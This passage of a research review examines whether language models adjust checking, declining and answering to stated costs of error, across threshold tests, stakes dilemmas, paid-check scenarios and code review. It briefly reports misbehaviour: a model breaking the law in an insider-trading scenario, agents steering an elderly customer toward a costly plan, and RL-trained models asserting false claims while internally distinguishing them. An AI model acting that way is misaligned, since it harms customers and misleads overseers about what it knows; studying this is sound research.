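| OLMo 2, released | 5 | 6 | 5 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| SmolLM3, released | 12 | 10 | 8 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| Mean of all 12 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

The extra line raised the average rate of declining at *t* = 0.75 from 20% to 91%. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The 91% alone doesn't show that the models were taking the threshold seriously, because the line also raised declining from 4% to 54% in prompts that stated no rule.

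The model already declined 93% of questions at the lowest threshold, so its rate had little room to rise. But Moon tested four other open models that declined between 38% and 66% of questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Other changes of wording also affected the average rate more than the threshold did. With *t* fixed at 0.75, asking for a reply of only a few words lowered the rate to 9%, while one paraphrase of the rule raised it to 35%. A line permitting the model to say "I don't know", without any threshold or scoring, produced a rate of 55%.

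Moon also counted the questions with reversals across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. With the rule alone, the share of questions with reversals averaged 13.5% and ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% across checkpoints. In OLMo 3, the share rose with each stage of training, from 30% to 37% to 40%. With the reply line and three thresholds, the share averaged 2% and was at most 7.6% for any checkpoint.

The next table compares the released models' shares with what random choice would produce at the same rates of declining.

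| Released model | Declined at *t* = 0.75 | Questions out of order | Expected from random choice at that rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo 3 | 70% | 40% | 71% |
| Tulu 3 | 5% | 8% | 18% |
| SmolLM3 | 10% | 8% | 34% |
| OLMo 2 | 5% | 2.5% | 18% |

The last column is calculated as if each model's rate were the same at all five thresholds, which is only roughly true. OLMo 3 stands out less on this comparison, because its share is a little over half of what random choice would give and Tulu 3's is a little under half. OLMo 2 has few reversals even for a model that seldom declines, because it tends to decline the same questions each time.

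When the prompt stated only the rule at *t* = 0.75, all 12 checkpoints scored lower than they would have by declining every question. This could reflect poor decisions, poor knowledge or both, since the checkpoints got only 35% to 61% right when Moon forced them to answer every question.

### When the prompt supplies the probability

A model might decline less often at a higher threshold because its estimate of its chance of being right has changed. Moon tried to rule this out by stating the probability in the prompt. Moon showed the model a question and its own earlier answer, told it that the answer had, for example, an 80% chance of being correct, stated the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or decline. Moon used 50 questions, seven probabilities from 20% to 95%, and thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

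At a stated probability of 80%, a model that follows the rule answers when the threshold *t* is 0.5 or 0.75 and declines when it is 0.9. Moon gave a score of 1 for following the rule exactly and 0 for ignoring the threshold. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The score is harsh, since a model whose choices shift gradually around the right threshold also scores well below 1.

The released OLMo 3 became more likely to answer than to decline at a probability of 55% when the stated threshold was 0.5, 64% when it was 0.75 and 68% when it was 0.9. This probability rose with the threshold, as it should, but by 13 points instead of 40. For the released Tulu 3, it fell from 11% to 7% to 5% across the same thresholds, so the model became more willing to answer as the rule became stricter.

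Tulu 3's fall looks like a reversal with the probability of error held constant, but this reading calls for caution because all three of its figures are below 20%, the lowest probability in the prompts, so they were extrapolated from a fitted curve. Tulu 3's decisions also depended about as much on its own assessment of the answer as on the probability in the prompt. OLMo 3's decisions depended almost entirely on the stated probability, so its weak response is better evidence that a model can have the probability and still not compare it with the threshold.

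Moon repeated the exercise without a real question, telling the model only that it had a candidate answer in a quiz. The average score rose from 0.037 to 0.182, and Tulu 3's checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. As Wu and colleagues found with their gamble, being able to apply a rule in the abstract did not guarantee using it on a real question. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with a real question. But when they had to judge their own answers, their rates of declining rose by only 3.4 and 2.6 points as the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9.

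### Applying the threshold outside the model

Reversals disappear if the model supplies only an answer and a probability, and a separate program compares the probability with *t*. Moon made each checkpoint answer every question, then asked it in a new conversation whether the answer was correct, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Moon converted this into a probability of being right using a statistical correction fitted to questions with known answers. Since the answer and probability for each question stay the same as *t* changes, raising *t* can only remove answers.

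| Stated threshold *t* | Answered: model decides | Answered: program decides | Gain over declining everything: model decides | Gain: program decides |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | +0.025 | +0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | +0.008 | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | +0.001 |

The figures are averages over the 12 checkpoints. Where the model decides, the prompt includes the reply line. Gains are scored with 1 for a correct answer, *t* for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. The program did clearly better at *t* = 0.5, mostly because it answered far more questions. At *t* = 0.75, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

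Monotonic decisions were not always good ones. Moon fitted the correction in this table to questions from the same collections as the test. When Moon instead fitted it to general trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure people and places, the program answered 29% of questions at *t* = 0.75 and scored worse than it would have by declining every question.

### Dilemmas in which the harm grows

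In the dilemmas of Libert and colleagues, a story conveys the stakes, and the agent can act or hold back. Besides the chemical leak, two scenarios involve customers. In one, a support agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost. The price rises over five levels, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. In the other, a prospective customer of a financial service asks about its data policies, and the agent can give the details or just link to the privacy policy. The data range from a name and email address to medical records.

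Only five of the 27 combinations of nine models and three scenarios had a monotonicity score *M* below 0.9. All five were in the customer scenarios, since every model scored 1 in the chemical leak. Llama 3.3 scored 0.57 in the data scenario. But a high score there often meant little, because most models gave details at nearly the same rate however sensitive the data were. For six of the nine models, this rate stayed close to one half.

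The stakes had the largest effect on recommendations of the expensive plan. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. GPT-5.4 also recommended it less often as the price rose to the fourth level, but more often at the fifth than at the fourth. The highest price harms the customer most, so an agent that avoided recommending the plan at the fourth level because of the harm had even more reason to avoid it at the fifth.

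GPT-5.4's upturn at the last step is a reversal if the price affects only the harm from a bad recommendation. But the price also affects what the company earns, so an agent that cared enough about revenue might have a reason to recommend the most expensive plan. The rates are also averages over five wordings, and the upturn may come from only some of them.

Wording had a large effect on all nine models. The 99-point gap between paraphrases of the same level came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a change of wording could move it as far as the whole range of prices did. GPT-5.4's largest gap was 97 points. Eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points, and the ninth, Mistral Large, reached 46.

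Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *CONTEXTADAPT*, compared low-stakes and high-stakes versions of dilemmas in medicine, law, finance and national security. The 12 models had to recommend an action and had no option to check first. Professional rules sometimes make an exception when the possible harm is serious enough, so the researchers wrote both versions to fall on the same side of any such threshold. The right action was therefore the same in both, but the models' behaviour differed by 10.3 percentage points on average. Naming the profession, or casting the model as an adviser instead of the decision-maker, had little effect. The results show that models react to stakes, but with only two levels they cannot show whether the effect would reverse at a third.

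### Paid checks

Chu and Huang tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, in 324 scenarios that required working with unreliable partners. Each scenario had three decisions, such as whether to rely on a partner's work, pay to check it, help, or take over. The prompt stated how the partners behaved and what everything cost, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly in 99% of decisions and the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 81%.

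Seven models were each given 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test one of two contributors before deciding whether to replace one of them. The test was worth its price in 42 scenarios and not in the other 32. Six of the seven models repeatedly bought tests that were not worth the price. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Together, the seven models bought 108 of these tests out of a possible 224.

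In one scenario, a team working on an archive could test a junior source for 0.30. The result would reduce the expected loss by only 0.046, so buying the test raised the total expected cost from 10.009 to 10.262. GPT-5.6 Sol skipped it and the other six models bought it. In 61 of the 108 cases, the test would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision. All but one of the needless tests were of the contributor who was going to stay. Some mistakes went the other way, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped a test that was worth buying.

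None of this shows whether the models would check less at a higher cost of error, because the partners, tests and later decisions differ between scenarios along with the costs. Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of closely matched situations, but they changed the partner's record or the process behind it, so they varied the evidence about *p* rather than *L*. Raising only the loss from a failed contribution, while keeping the price of the test the same, would turn one of their scenarios into a matched set with a paid check.

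The pairs show that a model can respond to evidence in the right direction and still choose badly. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed or kept their choice as they should have in all 36 pairs, but they made the best choice in both halves of 97%, 86% and 94% of pairs, respectively. In one pair, a basic contract was best if the partner had succeeded and a performance-based contract was best if the partner had failed. Gemini and Claude Sonnet chose the performance-based contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed one after a failure. In a test that varied the cost of error, a model that chose this way might start checking when the cost was still far too low to justify it, without producing any reversals.

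### Why some models look flat and others reverse

The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things and the models declined at different rates. RiskEval and Mohamadi and colleagues report averages for models that answered nearly every question, while Moon also compared decisions question by question. The results for Moon's own checkpoints look almost flat or visibly out of order, depending on whether the prompt includes the reply line. OLMo 3 with the rule alone had the most opportunities for a reversal because it was the only released model in the main set that both answered and declined a large share of the questions.

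Model size may matter, but the evidence is mixed. Moon's eight additional open models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. With the rule alone, their rates of declining changed by −3 to +6 points as *t* rose from 0.5 to 0.9. A 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3.1 declined 66% of questions at both thresholds, whereas the rate for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 fell from 80% to 68%. The four frontier models in the study by Kalai and colleagues declined more as the threshold rose. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a large model, declined about as often when Mohamadi and colleagues raised the penalty.

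Those two groups also used different questions. SimpleQA questions are about facts that a model either knows or doesn't, and models may decline them more readily than mathematics problems. Moon gave the four small released models 200 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA, and none declined detectably more at *t* = 0.9 than at *t* = 0.75. The type of question is therefore not enough on its own to make a model decline more when the stated cost of error rises. On this set, OLMo 3 scored −0.36 at *t* = 0.75, close to GPT-5's −0.31, but it declined 88% of the questions and got all 24 of its answers wrong.

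Training a model to reason before it answers did not reliably help either. OLMo 3 Think, the reasoning version, declined 35 of 100 questions at *t* = 0.75 and 38 at *t* = 0.9, a difference that chance could easily explain. Moon counted some of these replies as declining because they ran out of space before reaching an answer.

A stated threshold might be easier to follow than a penalty, because the model doesn't have to convert the penalty into a threshold. In Moon's small test of this, the decline rate at *t* = 0.75 was 24% when the prompt stated the equivalent penalty of 3 points and 20% when it stated the threshold. Moon did not vary the size of the stated penalty for all 12 checkpoints, so they might respond differently to a series of penalties.

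Sampling probably does not explain the averages. In the main experiment, Moon always took the most likely token, as Wu and colleagues did for their six main models. In Moon's repeated runs with sampling on, the four released models declined at rates between 2.8 points lower and 4.6 points higher than in the main experiment. Sampling can matter more in other situations. Libert and colleagues ran an older scenario about insider trading at several temperatures, which control how random a model's choices are. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5% of runs at a temperature of 0 and 53% at 0.6, while Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused at every temperature.

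The models changed their behavior much more when the stakes were part of a story than when they were set by a scoring rule. None of the penalty experiments produced a change comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 94-point fall in the sales scenario. But stories usually change more than the cost of a mistake. A cheap upgrade might be good for the elderly customer, while one that costs half a pension is not, so a model can judge each offer on its merits without weighing a probability against a loss. When Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi kept the right action the same, the average difference was far smaller.

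The newest proprietary models that these studies tested at several stated thresholds or penalties are Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were given thresholds, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which were given penalties. The most recent models that Libert and colleagues tested include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash appear only in the experiment with paid checks, which did not vary the cost of error alone. Claude Sonnet 5 was tested in that experiment, in the professional dilemmas, and in Kim and Jung's test at a single penalty.

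## What a reversal shows about a model's decision policy

If a model reliably phones to check the 100-euro parcel but ships the 1,000-euro parcel unchecked, in a matched set where only the parcel's value differs, no single pair of values for *p* and *c* explains both choices.

The reversal doesn't show which part of the calculation went wrong. The model's estimate of *p* may have changed between the two prompts, the model may have used a cost other than the stated one, or it may never have compared *pL* with *c*.

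If only the estimate changed, it must have changed a lot. Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the estimates at the two costs. Checking at *L*₁ requires *p*₁ to be at least *c*/*L*₁, and acting at *L*₂ requires *p*₂ to be at most *c*/*L*₂, so

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} \ge \frac{L_2}{L_1} .$$

A reversal between 100 and 1,000 euros requires a tenfold fall in *p*, while one between 100 and 200 requires only a halving. The same argument applies to the odds of being right when the model chooses between answering and declining. A model that declines at a penalty of 1 and answers at a penalty of 9 must have gone from at most 50% sure to at least 90% sure. A drifting estimate therefore explains reversals between similar stakes better than reversals between very different ones.

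### Noise and wording

Repeating each prompt many times tests whether a reversal is due to random variation. If the model still checks less often as the stakes rise, noise that is independent of the stakes can't be the cause.

Paraphrasing the prompt helps show whether its wording caused a fall in checking. The wording is probably the cause if checking falls in only one version, but no single sentence is likely to explain a fall that appears in all of them.

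Raising the stated loss from 100 to 1,000 euros also adds a digit to the prompt, and a model may react to the digit. To test this, an experimenter could state the same loss in euros and in cents, or put a large number somewhere irrelevant, such as the order reference. If the amount of checking changes with the digits while the loss stays the same, the reversal has little to do with the cost of error.

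### Probabilities that move with the stakes

A model's estimate of *p* should not depend on what a mistake would cost. An experimenter can check this by asking for the probability at each cost while keeping the evidence the same. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) reports this check on four models that reviewed patches (proposed changes to a program's code). The main test used 400 patches, two for each of 200 reported problems in Python projects. One patch in each pair had passed an automated test and the other had failed it.

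The model reviewers reported the probability that a patch would fail, then accepted or rejected it. They had no option to check because they could not run the code, and the closest option to declining was to reject. In one version of the prompt, accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one each carried a 1-point penalty. In the other, the penalty for accepting a bad patch was 10 points. The prompt also gave the resulting threshold for rejecting a patch, which was a failure probability of at least 50% in the first version and at least about 9.1% in the second.

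The reported probabilities differed between the two versions by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the reviewer. Some of this was noise, since answers also moved by 5 to 15 points when Kudum and colleagues repeated identical prompts in a smaller sample. For Grok 4.3, Mistral Medium 3.5 and GPT-5.5, changing the costs moved the answers clearly more than repeating the prompt did. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the difference was too small to tell apart from noise.

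In a separate set of 160 matched prompts per reviewer, raising the penalty for accepting a bad patch lowered the average reported probability of failure by 9.6 points for GPT-5.5, 7.9 for Mistral and 6.8 for DeepSeek. Grok's average rose by 0.1 points. Lowering the risk estimate when the penalty rises can produce a reversal. For comparison, telling Mistral that 10% of patches fail instead of 50%, which is a good reason to lower the estimate, reduced its average by only 9.4 points.

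An average can stay steady while individual answers change. Grok's individual answers moved by 13.6 points on average in the main test, although its overall average hardly moved in the separate set. Average confidence in RiskEval was also steady, but individual answers could have moved in both directions and cancelled out.

To measure the losses from these shifts, Kudum and colleagues applied the 9.1% threshold in code, first to the probabilities from the high-cost prompt and then to those from the equal-cost prompt. The next table gives the losses per problem, counting 10 for accepting the bad patch and 1 for rejecting the good one, so rejecting every patch loses 1 per problem.

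| Reviewer | Model decides, high-cost prompt | Code decides, high-cost probabilities | Code decides, equal-cost probabilities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

Moving the decision into code reduced the excess loss only a little, but using the equal-cost probabilities removed most of it. The losses imply that GPT-5.5 gave at least 51 of the 200 bad patches a probability below the 9.1% threshold when given the high cost, and only 2 when given equal costs.

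The gain came from rejecting nearly every patch. With the equal-cost probabilities, the code accepted at most 2.25% of patches and never did better than rejecting them all. The comparison shows that the high-cost prompt made the probabilities worse for this purpose, but it doesn't show that the equal-cost probabilities were good enough to use.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the cost from that of the printed threshold, because both changed together. In one set of prompts, the probability Mistral gave equalled the printed threshold in 37 of 80 cases, and in none of the matching prompts without that number. Mistral rejected the patch every time. It may have copied the number, or chosen to reject and then given a probability that fitted. Kudum and colleagues suggest testing this by varying the costs, the threshold and some irrelevant numbers independently.

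They did not count reversals. A reversal would require a model to reject a patch at equal costs and accept it at the higher cost. A model that follows the rule would do this only if its estimate of the risk fell from 50% or more to below 9.1%. The average fall of 7 to 10 points is far too small for that, though the estimates for some individual patches may have fallen far enough.

### Decisions that contradict the model's own probability

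A model may have a steady estimate and still not base its decisions on it. In the code-review experiment, decisions under the high-cost prompt agreed with the model's own reported probabilities in 88% to 98% of cases for Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5, compared with 74% for DeepSeek.

The models above were given the threshold. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, that were given only the costs or payoffs and had to work out the threshold themselves. When these six answered without showing any reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Their probabilities also shifted by 16 to 24 points, after allowing for noise, when payoffs appeared in the prompt.

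If a reversal disappears when the prompt states the probability *p*, the model's own estimate was probably the problem. If the reversal remains, the model is not combining *p* with the stated cost correctly. Moon ran a test of this kind, with a stated threshold and the option to decline, and found that the small models in the main set made only weak use of the threshold.

A model may also act on a different cost of error from the one in the prompt. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They gave medical cases to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. The models could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, the models reported the probability that the patient had the disease.

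From these answers, one can work backwards to the costs that best explain the choices. Leave deferral aside, and suppose a model starts diagnosing the disease once its probability reaches 20%. At that point, the expected costs of the two errors are equal:

$$0.2 \times c_{FN} = 0.8 \times c_{FP},$$

where *c*<sub>FN</sub> is the cost of missing the disease and *c*<sub>FP</sub> the cost of diagnosing it wrongly. The model is acting as if a missed case were four times as bad as a false alarm. Real choices are noisier, so Yamin and colleagues fitted a model in which options with lower expected costs are more likely but not certain.

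The researchers then asked the models to describe their own costs, and separately told them to adopt particular ones. The models' choices were fairly consistent with some set of costs, but all the models did poorly at describing the costs that explained their decisions and at adopting the ones they were given. If a model is told that the cost of missing the disease has risen but acts as if it had fallen, an experimenter would see a reversal even though the model's probability never changed.

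Yamin and colleagues also note that supplying the probability may change how the model weighs the errors as well as what it believes. They therefore estimated the costs again from the choices the model made with the probability supplied. If the estimated costs have changed, the test has not isolated the effect of the belief.

### Whether a reported probability is the one behind the choice

These diagnoses assume that the probability a model reports is the one it acts on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, worked out what must be true of the choices if that is so, without assuming any particular costs. Their agents need not always choose the best option. An agent chooses the probabilities *q<sub>a</sub>* of its actions to maximise

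$$\sum_a q_a v_a - C(q),$$

where *v<sub>a</sub>* is the expected utility of action *a*, and *C* is a strictly convex function that can spread the choices over several options. The familiar model in which better options are exponentially more likely is one example.

The first requirement is that the model's choice must not carry information about the outcome beyond what its reported probability carries. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of disease for each of 100 patients and treats 50 of them. If 40% of the treated patients and 20% of the others turn out to have the disease, the model's choices distinguish between patients to whom it gave the same probability. With enough cases to rule out chance, no agent of this kind that really believed 30% for every patient could produce that pattern.

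An agent that reports random numbers and acts at random also meets this requirement, so Yamin and colleagues add a second one, called cyclic monotonicity. For two beliefs *b*₁ and *b*₂, it requires

$$\big(q(b_1)-q(b_2)\big)\cdot\big(v(b_1)-v(b_2)\big) \ge 0 ,$$

where *q*(*b*) lists the probabilities of the actions at belief *b*, and *v*(*b*) lists their expected utilities. This is the swap argument again. Exchanging the agent's choices between the two beliefs must not raise the total expected utility. For longer lists of beliefs, the same must hold when the choices move round in a cycle.

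If the only options are to check or act, the rate of checking must not fall as the reported probability of error rises. We know the direction because checking is more useful relative to acting when acting would be a mistake. The original test doesn't assume this, because it looks for any utilities that fit the choices.

With a fixed belief and a perfect check, the same inequality requires that the rate of checking not fall as the cost of error rises. A reliable fall in the rate therefore rules out every agent in this broad class, not just exact minimisers of expected cost, provided that *p*, *c* and the function *C* are the same in both prompts.

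Yamin and colleagues applied their two tests to four sets of stylised medical cases. The models' choices reflected information about the patients that their reported probabilities left out, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. For those models, the reported probability is a reasonable guide to the probability behind the choice, at least in cases like these.

How the experimenter asks for the probability matters too. Yamin and colleagues asked for it in a separate conversation, so that neither answer could influence the other. Kudum and colleagues asked for it in the same reply as the decision, where a model could pick an action and then report a probability to match. But a separate question can miss a belief that shifts only when the model sees the costs. The training experiment used both methods, so it could measure the shift and the contradictions separately.

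### What training repairs

If small models ignore the stakes because they have never learned the rule, teaching them the rule should help. In one case from the training experiment, a student has passed none of nine university courses, and the model must decide whether to offer support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The model can offer support or withhold it, but it cannot check first or, when both costs are stated, decline to choose.

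Yamin and colleagues built 200 such cases from 20 public datasets. They used five cost ratios, with thresholds from 9.1% to 90.9%, and described each ratio in eight ways, for example as insurance, a bet or a choice between a certain and an uncertain payment. Each training example paired the model's own earlier probability with the best action given that probability, and did not include the actual outcome.

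Training reduced the excess shift in the models' probabilities from 16–24 points to 2–12 points when they answered directly. It also reduced contradictions between their probabilities and decisions. After Yamin and colleagues trained the models to write out the calculation, three of the larger ones contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases when the payoffs were described in a way they had seen in training.

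A model that made the same choice at every cost ratio could not have an error rate below 2% unless nearly all its beliefs were extreme. For any belief between 9.1% and 90.9%, at least one of the five cost ratios calls for acting and at least one for holding back, so such a model would be wrong at least a fifth of the time. Yamin and colleagues did not count reversals, but if a model's belief stays fixed within a set of five costs, any set with a reversal includes at least one decision that contradicts that belief. With an error rate below 2%, fewer than 10% of sets can therefore contain a reversal.

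Most of the models trained to answer directly applied the costs about as well on unfamiliar subjects as on familiar ones. But when training had left out a whole class of payoff descriptions, they contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of cases of that class. Three of the models trained to write out the calculation did worse on that class than they had before training, when a prompt had simply asked them to reason step by step. In contrast, new payoff descriptions hardly affected how much beliefs shifted under direct training, while new subjects increased the shift two- or threefold. It therefore makes sense to treat a shifting belief and a misapplied rule as separate faults.

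Before training, the models also often failed to notice whether a prompt stated the costs. In another test, half of the prompts gave both costs, and the rest replaced one or both with an irrelevant sentence. Untrained models that answered directly scored 11% to 43% at identifying which costs, if any, were missing, while always answering "none" would have scored 50%. A model that can't tell whether a cost is stated is unlikely to respond sensibly to its size. After training, all six models scored at least 85%.

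Penalising wrong answers during training can have a very different effect. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on school mathematics. Their method samples several replies to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The scoring rule was the same as in RiskEval, with 0 points for declining.

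The model started with an accuracy of 70.1%, so its break-even penalty was about 2.3. It ended up declining almost every problem in both runs with a penalty of about 9, but kept answering in the one run with a penalty of about 3. Bottman and Oblomkov explain such results as a race in which a model's accuracy may rise far enough to make answering worthwhile before the model stops trying.

A penalty of 9 should lead a model to decline only the problems on which it is less than 90% sure. Instead, the model adopted a new flat policy. The penalty stayed fixed within each run, so training never rewarded the model for answering at one penalty and declining at another. Bottman and Oblomkov note that Mohamadi and colleagues had seen a similar collapse under a harsh penalty.

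A model's policy depends on its earlier training as well as the final payoffs. In another of their tasks, a model judged whether a statement followed from a set of rules. It could claim without proof that the statement followed and receive a guaranteed payoff, or say that it did not follow and receive a larger one if a program accepted its evidence. When the statement did not follow, models trained on these payoffs from the start said so in only 20% to 47% of cases by the end of training. Models first rewarded only for valid proof or evidence said so in 78% to 82% of cases under the same final payoffs.

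An easier version of the task gives a clue about the cause. After training, ten models claimed that nearly everything followed. Bottman and Oblomkov had already fitted a simple classifier to the original model's internal activity. Applied to the ten trained models, it still ranked a true claim above a false one 92% to 99% of the time. The models' internal activity therefore still distinguished true claims from false ones, even though their answers mostly didn't.

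### A stable policy with errors, or no stable policy

Libert and colleagues offer two hypotheses about models whose choices change with irrelevant details. The first is that the model has an underlying policy, which an experimenter observes with errors that depend on the wording. The second is that the model has no underlying policy and makes inconsistent choices because it predicts text from the exact words it is given.

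Libert and colleagues consider both hypotheses compatible with their results, but each calls for a different remedy. If the model has a policy, training can target the fault, for example by teaching the model to scale its response to the stakes. If it has none, the researchers argue that training its outputs is not enough. Developers would have to rely on external limits, such as human oversight and restrictions on what the model may do.

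To test whether a model has a decision policy, an experimenter could estimate the model's probabilities and costs from its choices under some wordings, then try to predict its choices under others. If the predictions are good, it is useful to say that the model has a policy, whatever produces it internally. Averaging over wordings can't settle the question, because any collection of choices has an average, whether or not the model has a policy.

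The evidence so far suggests that models have decision policies that hold over a limited range. In the medical cases, the costs that Yamin and colleagues inferred from the models' choices helped predict how much a model would gain from a change in its costs, which suggests that the choices had some stable structure. The small models in the training experiment learned a rule that worked on new subjects but worked less well when the payoffs came in an unfamiliar form. Neither hypothesis, in its general form, fits these results well. A measured rate of checking is therefore best read as a fact about a model and a particular kind of prompt.

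Without waiting for an answer, an engineer can have a program outside the model compare the probability with the cost, as in Moon's version with a stated threshold. The code-review results suggest asking the model for the probability before it sees the costs.

### Stakes that exist only in the prompt

A model loses nothing when it gives a wrong answer in one of these tests, so it may have no reason to take the penalty seriously. Yamin and colleagues agree that it is hard to give a model credible incentives in a simulation, so they don't assume it wants any particular outcome.

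But indifference to imaginary losses would not produce reversals. A model that treated every stated loss as zero would have no reason to check at any stake, so its choice would never change. If it treated every loss as a tenth of the stated amount, the break-even cost in the shipping example would rise from 200 to 2,000 euros, but the model would still check only when the loss was above that point. Its choices would reverse for this reason only if it gave a larger loss less weight than a smaller one. That could happen if it took a 100-euro loss seriously but dismissed a loss of 10 million euros on one parcel as fictional. An experimenter can guard against this by using only plausible amounts.

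The objection is stronger when someone uses test results to predict what a deployed agent will do. Libert and colleagues accept that a scripted story with one decision at the end is not very realistic, but argue that a model whose choices are unstable in a controlled test won't become stable in a messier setting. That seems likely, but a model that passes a scripted test might still behave inconsistently when it has real tools, a long history and several goals at once. The code-review experiment was more realistic in that it used real software problems and recorded test results, but its costs were still only numbers in a prompt.

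### Coherent choices with bad aims or bad estimates

An agent can respond consistently to the wrong stakes. Suppose a shipping agent counts only what the seller would lose. It calls to check before shipping a 1,000-euro phone, but ships a customer's only copies of her late father's letters unchecked, because the seller would owe her almost nothing if they were lost. Its checking rises with the seller's potential loss, as it should, so a test that varied only that loss would show no reversals.

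Andrews points out that an agent can satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still have terrible beliefs and aims. He cites Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models mostly satisfied such axioms but sometimes had unappealing goals. An agent like this might do less harm if it were less consistent. Libert and colleagues recommend using their consistency measures to evaluate models and not as a reward in training, because the easiest way for a model to score well may be to hold one firm preference everywhere.

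A model's estimates can also be wrong without causing a reversal. Flat policies have no reversals, and neither do policies that switch from acting to checking once, at the wrong cost. If the true probability of error is 5% and the model estimates 0.5%, its break-even cost is 2,000 euros instead of 200, so it will ship a 1,000-euro parcel unchecked when it should phone. The training method of Yamin and colleagues would not correct this, because it teaches models to act on their existing beliefs, accurate or not.

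An outside program that applies the threshold can't produce reversals, but weak estimates limit it too. Kudum and colleagues built such a system, which combined each reviewer's estimate, made without any mention of costs, with a second model's estimate. At equal costs, it accepted 58% to 68% of patches and lost 0.69 to 0.85 points per problem, compared with 1 for rejecting everything. When accepting a bad patch cost ten times as much, the system rejected every patch, including the half that worked, because its estimates were too weak to do better. Even GPT-5.5, the best single reviewer, had an average squared error of 0.222, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.
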